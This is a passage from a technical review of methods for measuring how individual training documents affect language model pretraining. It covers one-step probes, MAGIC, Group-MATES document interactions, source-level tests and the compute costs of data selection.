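| True effect on the final reference loss | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 16 |
| 0.0002 | 1,600 |
| 0.00002 | 160,000 |
| 0.0000004 | 400 million |

The last row is a generous guess at the average contribution of one sequence in a MATES run. It is the average reduction of 0.0002 per step, estimated earlier, divided by the 512 sequences in a batch. Some documents surely matter far more than average, but detecting even an effect 50 times larger would take about 160,000 runs in each group.

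Pairing runs with and without the document on the same seed reduces the noise. If the final losses within pairs correlate at ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.99 would reduce 400 million to 4 million. But pairing doesn't remove variation in the effect itself from seed to seed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard reused the starting parameters within each comparison, and their scores still differed between seeds.

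### Why a probe is more precise

A probe avoids nearly all of this noise because it compares losses on the same reference examples before and after a single step from the same parameters, with no later steps in which a small difference could grow. If the researcher repeats the probe with the same settings, only rounding and small variations in how the hardware orders its arithmetic can change the result. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of about 0.000001 for its loss evaluations with 32-bit numbers. The example score of 0.0004 from the first section is about 400 times larger.

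The probe is this precise because it measures only the effect on one checkpoint, and a checkpoint from the same stage of another run could give a different score. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment gives a rough idea of how much scores differ between runs. For one of their measures, they trained on a single image at a time and credited the image with the resulting change in test loss, which amounts to summing probes taken during the run. The measure's Spearman correlation between runs with different starting parameters was 0.69 for digits and 0.65 for letters, compared with 0.43 and 0.50 between runs with different data orders. Immediate effects therefore carried over to other runs to some extent, whereas the leave-one-out effects hardly did.

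### What happens to an injected document

Measuring a gain precisely at one step doesn't show that it lasts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked such gains directly by inserting invented passages into the pretraining data of OLMo, an openly released language model. One passage describes a fictional government of Mars. Because the facts are invented, the model can't learn them from anywhere else.

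Chang and colleagues resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, with the optimiser state restored. Each passage took up part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048. Some passages appeared once, some ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and some ten times in different wording. After every step, they measured the probability of a missing phrase in three kinds of test sentence. The first repeated a sentence from the passage, the second paraphrased one, and the third required the model to combine several statements.

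The probability rose soon after the model trained on a passage, but it took several steps to peak because of Adam's momentum. With the usual weight of 0.9 on past gradients, and if the scaling of the step stays constant, the first step applies only a tenth of the total movement a gradient eventually causes, and the first 50 steps apply more than 99%. A one-step probe that starts from saved optimiser state therefore measures only the beginning of a document's immediate effect. To first order, this shrinks all scores by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

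After the peak, the gain faded roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The table's three columns give the rates of decline for the 7-billion-parameter model at checkpoints trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. A higher number means faster forgetting.

| Passages and test sentences | 170 billion | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
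|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passage, same sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Repeated passage, paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Repeated passage, combined statements | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Reworded passage, same sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reworded passage, paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Reworded passage, combined statements | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues found that forgetting of repeated passages was slower at the last checkpoint. They attribute this to its lower learning rate, because the difference disappeared when all three checkpoints were trained at the same constant rate. The immediate gain didn't grow as pretraining progressed, but it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

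The table shows that gains fade at different rates, so the ranking just after one step can differ from the ranking later. Verbatim recall usually gained the most at first and faded faster than the ability to combine statements. Exact repetition also produced larger immediate gains than rewording, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached a similar level. A score taken right after one step would overrate text that the model memorises quickly and soon forgets.

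When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the immediate gain grew but forgetting sped up. By extrapolation, the gain would disappear completely dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. A probe trains on a single sequence, an extreme case of a small batch, so the size of its score is a poor guide to how much of the gain would remain after ordinary training.

Unlike a probe on LAMBADA or another task, the experiment tests the model on the facts in the passage itself. Nothing else in the corpus mentions these facts, so no later text can refresh them. Ordinary documents share vocabulary, facts and patterns of reasoning with many others, so later text may preserve what the model learned from a document, but it may also make the document redundant, like the second page on tide mills. A document that improves a general skill could keep its effect for longer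 than an invented fact does, but these measurements don't test this.

### Random subsets in place of single documents

Removing one document at a time is inefficient because each run provides information about only one document. With datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, the researcher instead trains many models on different random subsets, records a loss for each model, and fits a regression that predicts the loss based on which documents were in the subset. The linear version has the same additive form as DsDm, with one coefficient per document.

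If each subset contains half the corpus, every document appears in about half of the runs, so the same runs can be used to estimate every document's effect. This removes the need for separate runs per document, but the factor (σ/δ)² in the calculation above remains. The regression also has to separate each document's effect from those of all the others. Datamodels are therefore practical for small models that a researcher can train thousands of times, but not for ordinary pretraining.

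The framework also supplied a standard test for other attribution methods, the linear datamodelling score. The researcher removes random subsets of the training data, often 1% each, retrains after each removal, and computes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the effects of examples add up, the Pearson correlation over random subsets equals the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true scores of single examples. A high score is therefore indirect evidence that a method's scores for individual examples correlate with the true ones, even though the test removes many examples at once.

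### Differentiating through a fixed run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid training noise by fixing it. They hold the starting parameters, data order and all other random choices constant, so the final model depends only on the weight given to each training example. They then calculate the derivative of the final loss with respect to every weight:

1. Compute the gradient of the target loss with respect to the final model's parameters.
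2. Go back one training step and calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the loss through that update.
3. Carry the gradient back through the update, including the optimiser's running averages, and repeat until the start of the run.
4. Add up each example's contributions from all the steps that used it.

Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function, although it describes one training run rather than a shift in an optimum. To first order, it is the quantity that the trajectory formula from the theory section approximates, and it also works with Adam.

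The MAGIC paper compared the method's predictions with actual retraining after removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the largest model tested, the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2B fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also nearly perfect for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the derivative describes only small changes.

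The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which aim to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC predicts the outcome of one specific run, so it is precise for the same reason the probe is. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would predict the average over runs.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training for each loss it is applied to. That adds up to a lot of compute for thousands of separate test questions, but the average loss over a reference set is a single number and needs only one backward pass. A weighted combination of losses is also a single number, so Chen and colleagues estimate scores for many questions from a few such combinations. MAGIC also requires training in which small changes to the weights have smooth effects, which isn't true of many standard training recipes. According to Ilyas and Engstrom,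 a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand usually fix this, but the scores then exclude the data from those steps.

### MAGIC in pretraining from scratch

MAGIC works much less well over a long pretraining run than over a short fine-tuning run. Lee and colleagues trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. In the smaller model, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵², far more than a 32-bit number can hold, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With 12 removed subsets per seed, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

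MAGIC's predictions were much more accurate over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model and trained each for 100 more steps on new data. They repeated this 48 times per checkpoint, leaving out a different 1% of the text blocks each time. The typical correlation between the predicted and measured losses was at least 0.99 at three checkpoints and at least 0.86 at the fourth. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 over a stretch of 400 steps, although that run also used smaller batches, which may have contributed.

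Even accurate rankings did not carry over to other runs. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimiser and scored the same blocks again, the Spearman correlation with the original scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. The kinds of text with large effects were more consistent across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were repeatedly overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

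### One-step scores compared with retraining

The short reruns also test one-step estimates. On the same removed subsets, Lee and colleagues found that gradient products from a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with the measured losses, while MAGIC's correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. If this held for probes, a one-step score would be a poor predictor of effects on a model even 100 steps later. But the models were trained with AdamW, and the plain gradient product omits AdamW's rescaling and the curvature correction, which an actual probe would include. It is unclear how much of the failure comes from these omissions and how much from looking only one step ahead.

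Nguyen and colleagues took an extra training step on each training image, starting from finished models. The average effect of that step agreed with the gradient formulas, apart from differences in sign, but did not correlate with the average effect of leave-one-out retraining. They conclude that the extra step and the gradient formulas capture a local change in the model, while leave-one-out retraining captures a global one. They used a two-layer network and 150 images, and measured the effect of the extra step only at the end of training, when the model had already learned from every image.

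We found no 2026 experiment that compares one-step probes of single documents with complete pretraining reruns. In their work on tracing invented facts, Yu and colleagues say that retraining large models to verify attributions is computationally prohibitive. The calculation above suggests that noise would make most such comparisons uninformative even for small models.

Choosing training data may not require a forecast of each example's final effect. Deng and colleagues compared selecting examples by their estimated effect over a whole completed run with selecting them by their estimated effect a few steps ahead in the current run. Selecting by the short-range estimate did as well or better on two digit classifiers and two fine-tuning tasks for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They attribute this to errors that build up in long-range estimates, so the true long-range effect could still be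 the better guide if it could be measured.

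## Experiments on groups: whether single-document effects add up

Each 10,000-step stage of a MATES run uses about 5 million sequences, but the selection relies on scores from probes of one sequence at a time. Yu and colleagues connect the two with an additivity assumption, under which each document has the same influence whatever else is in the batch:

influence of batch B = sum of the influences of all x in B

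DsDm makes a similar assumption about whole training sets. If documents' effects don't add up, a researcher has to compare combinations, and a pool of 80,000 documents already contains 3.2 billion pairs.

Training code normally averages gradients over a batch, so to first order a batch's influence is the average of its documents' influences rather than the sum. For batches of equal size, the average and the sum differ only by a constant factor.

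### Many copies of one page

Suppose part of the reference loss depends on knowing about tide mills and equals ½(1 − θ)², where θ is a parameter that starts at 0. Two nearly identical pages on tide mills each have this same loss function. With an SGD learning rate of 0.4, one step on either page moves θ to 0.4 and lowers this part of the reference loss from 0.50 to 0.18, so each page scores 0.32.

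The second step moves θ to 0.64 and lowers the loss to 0.065, for a total gain of 0.435. The second page contributes only 0.115 of that. Additivity predicts a gain of 0.64 from training on both pages, which exceeds the maximum possible gain of 0.50.

Choosing pages by individual score can therefore select the wrong ones. Suppose a third page, on an unrelated subject, lowers another part of the reference loss by 0.20. The two highest-scoring pages are still the tide-mill pages, which together lower the loss by 0.435, but one tide-mill page and the unrelated page would lower it by 0.52.

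Smaller steps postpone the problem. The table repeats the example with a learning rate of 0.004 and one step per copy.

| Copies of the page | Sum of individual scores | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00798 | 0.00795 |
| 16 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 0.50 |

For two documents in sequence, expanding the losses to second order gives the size of the error:

influence of x₁ then x₂ ≈ influence of x₁ + influence of x₂ − η²(r · H₂g₁) − η²(g₁ · H_R g₂)

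Here H₂ is the Hessian of the second document's loss. The first correction arises because training on x₁ changes the gradient of x₂, and the second because it changes the slope of the reference loss. For two copies at the lower learning rate, each correction is 0.000016, and together they account for the whole shortfall. Either correction can also have the opposite sign, in which case the pair helps more than the sum predicts.

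### Batches of 16

The main evidence for additivity in pretraining is a check in the appendix of MATES. Yu and colleagues ran 80,000 probes on a pool of 80,000 documents. Each probe was a single training step on a batch of 16, so a document appeared in 16 batches on average. They then estimated each document's contribution from the batches that included it, using LASSO, a form of linear regression that shrinks small coefficients towards zero. These estimates had the 0.898 correlation with single-document scores mentioned earlier, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the scores are not sensitive to batch size if the model state is the same.

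Earlier research provides similar evidence for influence functions. According to *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024), Koh and colleagues (2019) found a surprisingly strong correlation between the predicted and actual effects of large groups of training points, although they worked mainly with linear classifiers.

The batch regression assumes that document effects add up and treats any interaction between documents as error. The high correlation shows that a document's average contribution to a batch ranks much like its individual score, but it doesn't show how well individual scores predict the influence of a particular batch. A direct test would predict the influence of new batches from the single-document scores and compare the predictions with measurements.

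The check also can't detect the kind of redundancy in the tide-mill example. All gradients in a batch come from the same parameters, before the model has learned anything from the other documents. Sixteen copies of a page have the same average gradient as one copy, so under SGD the batch gets exactly the page's individual score. The copies become redundant only at the next step. If the batches were random, near-duplicates also rarely shared a batch. For a document with one near-duplicate in the pool, the chance that the two share any of its 16 batches is about 0.3%.

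### Greedy selection by group influence

The strongest evidence against additivity comes from Group-MATES, a successor to MATES that selects documents by their joint effect. In the February 2025 preprint, Yu and colleagues compared selecting documents by individual influence with selecting them greedily by group influence. The greedy method starts with the most influential document, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the group.

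The two methods chose mostly the same documents when the pool of candidates was small. Their choices diverged quickly once the pool exceeded about a hundred documents, which is fewer than a typical pretraining batch contains.

Yu and colleagues then trained on the selections during a 100-step decay stage. Each method selected 20% of the data, and they repeated the experiment with five data splits. They report that greedy group selection nearly doubled the performance gain. The difference looks even larger in their chart, where the labeled gain over random selection is 15.0% for individual influence and 37.6% for group influence. These are relative gains in the average score on 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing. The scores were between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a gain of 37.6% is only about 0.04 in absolute terms.

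Some of this advantage may come from prediction errors rather than interactions between documents. In their detailed account of the decay-stage experiment, Yu and colleagues describe the greedy selection as an upper bound on group influence. The individual scores, however, come from a trained data influence model, and its errors would widen the gap even if document effects added up exactly.

A fairer comparison is between two trained predictors, with and without interactions. After the decay stage, the one with interactions had a relative performance advantage of 6%. It also reached a lower reference loss, but only after the initial steps. That timing fits the tide-mill example, in which redundancy does little harm at first and more as similar documents accumulate. In a full pretraining run, leaving interactions out of the selection removed about a third of Group-MATES's gain over random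 data.

Greedy selection is far too slow to use on a whole corpus. Choosing 600 documents from a pool of 3,000 would take about 1.6 million group measurements, ten times the number of probes in a MATES run. It also does not guarantee the best group, because it can miss two documents that help only when used together.

### Why both results can hold

The batch check tests whether a document keeps its rank when it shares one step with 15 others. In the decay-stage experiment, the model trains on many selected documents over 100 steps, and earlier documents change what it can learn from later ones.

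The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of documents. A group of 16 contains 120 pairs, and a group of 100 contains 4,950. If most pairs overlap slightly, the group's effect can be only a little below the sum of the single-document effects for 16 documents but well below it for 100.

Documents that score highly on the same reference set tend to help for similar reasons, so a selected group is probably more redundant than a random one. A test on random batches would then underestimate redundancy in selected groups, where it matters most.

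Two rankings with a correlation of 0.898 can still differ considerably on which documents are best. If the scores follow bell curves, the two rankings share only about three quarters of their top fifth.

An experiment in MATES provides further weak evidence of redundancy. If the predicted scores were accurate and additive, always taking the highest-scoring documents should work best. Yu and colleagues tested this rule between steps 40,000 and 50,000, and average accuracy was 45.2, compared with 45.8 for their usual weighted sampling. They attribute the drop to reduced diversity, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

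### Probing documents in pairs

In the Group-MATES preprint, Yu and colleagues measure interactions with the two-document probe from the first section, which takes one step on x₁ and then another on x₂:

influence of the pair = L(R, θ) − L(R, θ″)

where θ″ stands for the parameters after both steps. Because the second gradient comes from a model that has already trained on x₁, this probe can detect redundancy that a single batch step misses. Its reference set is 128 examples from FLAN.

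However, the pair probe may exaggerate interactions, for the same reason a single probe exaggerates the curvature correction. Relative to the documents' direct effects, an interaction in the probe is about 512 times larger than it would be in training with batches of 512. Interactions can still matter in training because each document may overlap with thousands of others.

Yu and colleagues collected 80,000 pairs and trained a relational data influence model on the results. This network converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers h, and multiplies it by learned weights w to predict the document's individual influence. It then predicts the influence of the pair as

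w · h₁ − α · (sim(h₁, h₂)/β − 1) · (w · h₂)

The similarity between the embeddings ranges from −1 to 1, and α and β are trainable numbers that both start at 1. At those starting values, the formula simplifies to

w · h₁ + (1 − sim(h₁, h₂)) · (w · h₂)

The first document always counts in full. The second counts in full if the similarity is 0, not at all if it is 1, and double if it is −1. In the first tide-mill example, a similarity of 0.64 would give 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.32 = 0.435, which matches the actual gain.

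Random pairs provide little information because most documents in a corpus are only weakly related. Yu and colleagues therefore used a first version of the model to find more informative pairs. They chose documents with very high or very low predicted influence and matched each with others especially similar or dissimilar to it. One round of this raised the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured influence by up to 0.2, while a second round added little. The resulting model also predicted the influence of individual documents better than the MATES predictor, although it was trained on pairs.

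### Cancellation and amplification

Cancellation occurs when the second document contributes less after the first than it would alone, which corresponds to a positive similarity in the formula. Yu and colleagues give the example of two texts on education. One says schools should teach history, science and the arts while parents pass on their philosophy and spiritual practices. The other says teachers are becoming more relevant, in a new role. Yu and colleagues attribute the cancellation to the texts' conflicting perspectives, but the shared subject and vocabulary could also explain it.

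Amplification occurs when the second document contributes more after the first, which corresponds to a negative similarity. In the paper's example, the first document solves the equation x − 4z = 44 using the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the second defines the greatest common divisor. The model apparently gains more from the definition after training on a problem that uses it. Both examples are cases where the predictor agreed with the measurement, so they illustrate the two effects but don't show how common either effect is.

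The relational model captured cancellation well but predicted amplification poorly, especially in the strongest cases, where similarity was between −1 and −0.5. Yu and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. One possible reason is that the formula represents amplification as dissimilarity, even when the documents are about the same subject, as the worked problem and the definition are. The network has to give such documents opposing embeddings while also using those embeddings to predict each document's individual influence.

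The formula also can't represent strong amplification throughout a large group, such as the chapters of a textbook that build on one another, though it can within a pair. This is because the average pairwise similarity among n embeddings can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two documents but about −0.01 for a hundred.

To select a large group, the preprint adds documents one at a time, scoring each candidate by the sum of its predicted pair influences with all the documents already chosen. (The printed rule selects the minimum, which is inconsistent with the definition of pair influence, where higher is better, so one of the signs must be reversed in practice.) With α and β at 1, dividing the sum by the number of chosen documents and dropping a constant leaves

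candidate's influence − average of (similarity to a chosen document × that document's influence)

This rule penalises candidates that resemble the selection as a whole. Because the penalty is an average, being an exact copy of one of a thousand selected documents barely lowers a candidate's score, so the rule is better at preventing too much of one kind of text than at removing duplicates. It also ignores interactions that require three or more documents.

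Even this rule takes too long to run on a full corpus, so Yu and colleagues divided the documents into 10,000 clusters with similar embeddings and selected within each cluster separately. They found that similarities between clusters were mostly near zero, so ignoring them should lose little of the cancellation. Amplification between clusters is harder to rule out because the model predicts it poorly.

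*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, collects the predictor's training labels differently. It samples training trajectories of the language model and measures data influence along them, instead of probing isolated pairs. Longer trajectories should reveal effects that build up over several documents, which a pair can't show. The predictor still weights individual influence by relationships between documents, and documents are still selected within clusters.

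### Testing a whole source

In the coarsest measurement, researchers test an entire source of text, such as a collection of mathematics pages. They take a partly trained model, run the final phase of training with and without the source, and compare the results. In *Does Your Data Spark Joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. They increased the share of specialised sources at the end of training, then removed individual sources from that phase to estimate what each contributed. The full specialised mixture raised scores by up to 6.9 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 8.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

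Meta used a similar test for Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Its researchers took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and reduced the learning rate to zero while training it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% from the source under test and 70% from the usual mixture.

These tests can't identify which documents in a source are useful. If half of them help and half do harm, the source may appear worthless. The result also depends on the text the source replaces and on what the model has already learned from the source. Removing the source only from the final phase measures the value of more exposure at that point, not the source's value over the whole run.

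In return, a source test can detect effects far too small to measure one document at a time. The 200-step decay stage in MATES uses 102,400 sequences, so a source that makes up 30% of the data supplies about 30,000. If each sequence contributed 0.0000004, the average from the previous section, and the effects roughly added up, the total would be about 0.012, six times the assumed variation between runs. One run with the source and one without would probably be enough to detect that, whereas detecting the effect of a single sequence would take 400 million runs in each group.

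A source test also includes interactions between documents without having to model them, and it can measure accuracy on tasks where a single training step would change almost no answers. This matters most for documents that help only in combination. Each page of an algebra course might score near zero in a probe because it depends on the other pages, but training on the whole course could still make the model better at solving equations.

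## Cost accounts: from thousands of probes to a whole corpus

Choosing individual documents requires a score for every candidate. Probing a whole pool would take about a hundred times as much GPU time as the pretraining run, so researchers probe a small sample and train a smaller network to predict the other scores. A newer approach approximates the scores from gradients that training already computes.

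### What one probe costs

MATES (Yu et al.) reports about 2.5 seconds per probe on one GPU for its 1-billion-parameter model. The 160,000 probes in a full run therefore take about 111 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on eight GPUs. Pretraining took four days on the same GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours.

They also count arithmetic operations. The probes used 0.83 × 10¹⁹ in total, or about 5.2 × 10¹³ each. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and a backward pass takes four, so for a model with N parameters

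operations per probe ≈ N × (6 × document tokens + 2 × reference tokens)

One training step on 1,024 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² operations, roughly an eighth of the reported total. Evaluating the reference set after the step accounts for nearly all the rest. The loss before the step has to be computed only once per checkpoint.

The reported operation count is probably too low. It implies only about 22 tokens per reference example, but LAMBADA passages average about 75 words. At 75 tokens per passage, a probe would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. The main run performed about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations per second on each GPU, so such a probe would take 2.5 seconds at that speed, which matches the reported time. GPU time is therefore the safer measure. The probes added 14% to the GPU time of pretraining, compared with less than 5% by the reported operation count.

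MATES keeps one in five candidates, so a run on 25 billion tokens needs a pool of about 125 billion tokens, or 122 million sequences. Probing each sequence once would take about 85,000 GPU-hours, 110 times as many as pretraining. A GPU could train on 23 sequences in the time one probe takes.

More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total GPU-hours. Using 128 LAMBADA passages instead of 1,024 would reduce the total to about 13,000 GPU-hours, according to the formula. That is still more than 17 times what pretraining takes, and the scores would depend more on which passages happened to be in the set. Even with no reference evaluation, one training step per candidate would take five times as many GPU-hours as the pretraining run.

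### Predicting the scores that nobody measured

The data influence model in MATES is a BERT-base network that outputs a single number. Its prediction is w · h, the individual-influence term of the Group-MATES formula, where h is the average of the network's last-layer vectors over the sequence. Yu and colleagues train the network for five epochs to minimise the squared difference between this prediction and the normalised probe score, holding back 10% of the probed sequences for testing.

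Yu and colleagues run new probes and update the predictor every 10,000 steps. At step 40,000, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with fresh probe scores. For comparison, they also trained static predictors on probes from a single checkpoint, taken at step 10,000 or step 50,000 of a run on random data. These predictors' correlation with fresh probe scores stayed below 0.5 throughout. The difference may be partly because the static predictors learned from a separate run, not just because their labels were older.

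If the scores are normally distributed, a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 places about 58% of the best fifth of documents in its own top fifth. A correlation of 0.5 gives 44%, and random guessing gives 20%. A refreshed predictor is clearly better than a static one but still misses many of the documents that probes would rank highest.

Updating an existing predictor takes fewer probes than training a new one. At step 40,000, a predictor updated from the step-30,000 version needed less than half as many labels as one trained from ordinary BERT. MATES can therefore use fewer probes after the first round. Larger predictors were more accurate, but the improvement levelled off at BERT-large, possibly because there were too few labels to train it well. The predictors also did better on reference tasks whose probe scores were more spread out.

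### The published breakdowns

The table shows the computation for MATES and Group-MATES, in units of 10¹⁹ operations. Group-MATES uses a predictor about the size of BERT-base, and its figures come from the preprint by Yu and colleagues.

| | MATES, 410M | MATES, 1B | Group-MATES, 412M | Group-MATES, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.35 | 17.67 | 8.00 | 24.00 |
| Probes | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.01 |
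| Training the predictor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Finding informative pairs | – | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Scoring the pool | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Selection as share of total | 21.7% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 6.7% |

For the smaller MATES model, running the predictor over the pool took five times as many operations as the probes. The number of operations depends on the sizes of the pool and the predictor but not on the language model's size, so it was the same for both MATES models and made up a smaller share of the total for the larger one. Per sequence, the predictor used roughly 1/400 as many operations as a probe of the 1-billion-parameter model.

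Scoring can still take a lot of compute when the pool is very large. The pool in the Group-MATES experiments holds about 1.64 trillion tokens. A forward pass through the BERT-base predictor does arithmetic with about 86 million parameters, so scoring the whole pool would take about 28 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than pretraining the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The reported figure is 0.65 × 10¹⁹, about 2% of that, so the predictor evidently scored only a small part of the pool.

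### A rerun in which selection cost more than training

*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) reran MATES on a model with 124 million parameters and found a much larger overhead. Selection took 42.94 of 76.80 GPU-hours, or 56%. Training the same model on the same amount of randomly chosen text, 33.6 billion tokens, took 28.8 GPU-hours. A version that started selecting later took 66.5 GPU-hours, and selection was again 56% of the total.

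Most of the difference comes from model size. The language model in this rerun has 12 layers with a width of 768, the same as BERT-base, so the predictor is about as large as the model it selects data for. Training the language model takes about 8.6 × 10⁸ operations per token. MATES chooses each training token from five candidates, and processing those five with BERT-base takes about the same number of operations. Scoring the pool alone therefore roughly doubles the computation, whereas it adds only around a tenth for a model with 1 billion parameters.

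Each probe also required more computation, because it evaluated the loss on 153,600 reference tokens from five tasks, about twice the estimate above for LAMBADA. With eight rounds of selection, Fan and Jaggi ran about 220,000 probes, compared with 160,000 in the original.

The reported timings allow a rough split between probes and pool scoring. The first round, with 80,000 probes, took 9.01 GPU-hours, and later rounds, with 20,000 probes, took about 4.7. The 60,000 extra probes therefore took about 4.3 GPU-hours, or a quarter of a second each, including the extra predictor training. At that rate, probes took about 16 GPU-hours over the whole run, and pool scoring took most of the remaining 27.

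Neither the 56% nor the 11.5% applies directly to a large pretraining run. Pool scoring becomes a smaller share as the language model grows, but the cost of a probe grows in proportion to the model. By the formula above, the cost of probes relative to pretraining is

number of probes × (document tokens + reference tokens / 3) / training tokens

The size of the model cancels out. For MATES with 75 tokens per passage, this gives about 16%, close to the 14% measured by time. The same number of probes would take up only about 0.4% of a run on 1 trillion tokens. But a run that long would probably need more than five refreshes, and a larger model might need more labels for an equally accurate predictor.

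### Gradient products from the ordinary backward pass

Gradient products do not require a separate training step for each document, but calculating a gradient for every candidate still takes a lot of computation. In the MATES comparison at 410 million parameters, selection with LESS took 240 × 10¹⁹ operations, 38 times as many as pretraining. DsDm took 4.4 × 10¹⁹ and MATES 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Storing separate gradients also takes a lot of memory, proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters, according to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026). For 16 documents and a model with 1 billion parameters, that is 16 billion numbers.

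Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid both problems with a technique they call the ghost dot-product. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights. The backward pass calculates a second vector b, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is the outer product of these vectors, a table in which every entry of a multiplies every entry of b. The inner product of two such tables simplifies to

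(a₁ ⊗ b₁) · (a₂ ⊗ b₂) = (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

For example, if a₁ = (1, 2), b₁ = (3, 1), a₂ = (2, 0) and b₂ = (1, 1), the first gradient table has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the second has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Their inner product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The shortcut multiplies a₁·a₂ = 2 by b₁·b₂ = 4 and also gives 8, without building either table. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, each table would have 4.2 million entries, but the shortcut uses only vectors of length 2,048. For text, a document's gradient is a sum of such tables, one per token.

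The calculation works as follows:

1. Add the reference example to the training batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on the sum of all the losses. Each example's output affects only its own loss, so the pass yields a separate a and b for every example.
3. In each linear layer, calculate the product of every document with the reference example.
4. Add up the products over all layers to get each document's gradient product.

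Wang and colleagues tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model. Training with the scores took almost the same time as training without them. A second-order version that accounts for interactions within the batch took about twice as long, because it needs another backward pass. Both versions were more than 30 times faster than calculating each gradient separately.

These scores take little extra compute only for documents that the model trains on anyway. A selector also has to score documents that it then rejects, and each of these needs its own forward and backward pass. *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the ghost technique to score a large batch, then trains on the best part of it. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) measures an overhead of 8.6% for GREATS in fine-tuning. GREATS reached the final score of ordinary training in 88% of the steps but 96% of the time, because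 selection took up most of the time saved by training for fewer steps.

Fan and colleagues calculated how many candidates such a selector should read. If scores follow a bell curve, the best half of the candidates average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, the best quarter 1.27 and the best sixteenth 1.97. Divided by the number of candidates read per document kept, these gains are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.12. The gain per candidate is highest when the selector reads two for each one it keeps, so stricter selection soon stops being worth the extra reading. Even at that ratio, selection did worse than ordinary training for the same number of tokens read.

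Published overheads for this kind of selection differ widely. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) combine the ghost technique with random compression of the gradients in *OPUS*. They report an overhead of less than 5%, with training taking 2,083 minutes compared with 1,985 for random data. In Fan and Jaggi's rerun at 124 million parameters, a step with OPUS took 4.35 times as long as an ordinary step when it selected fixed-length sequences and 7.27 times as long when it selected whole documents. Differences in software, hardware and model size may explain part of the gap. The lower figure is still surprising, because both versions have to pass candidates through the language model.

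### A linear scorer trained alongside the model

Fan and Jaggi's own method, DAiSy, applies the ghost technique only to documents that the model trains on. It uses the resulting scores as labels for a linear scorer, which ranks new candidates without passing them through the language model. Before training begins, another network, XLM-RoBERTa-base, converts every document into an embedding of 768 numbers, which stays fixed.

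1. After a warm-up of 2,500 steps, the selector starts reading a window of candidates at each step, with between 2 and 64 times as many tokens as the training batch.
2. It multiplies each candidate's embedding by a vector of learned weights w and selects the documents with the highest results.
3. The language model trains on the selected documents. On every fourth step, the backward pass also provides their gradient products with the reference set.
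4. Within each batch, the method replaces these products with ranks, spread out to follow a bell curve. A single extreme document would otherwise supply about 15% of a batch's variance.
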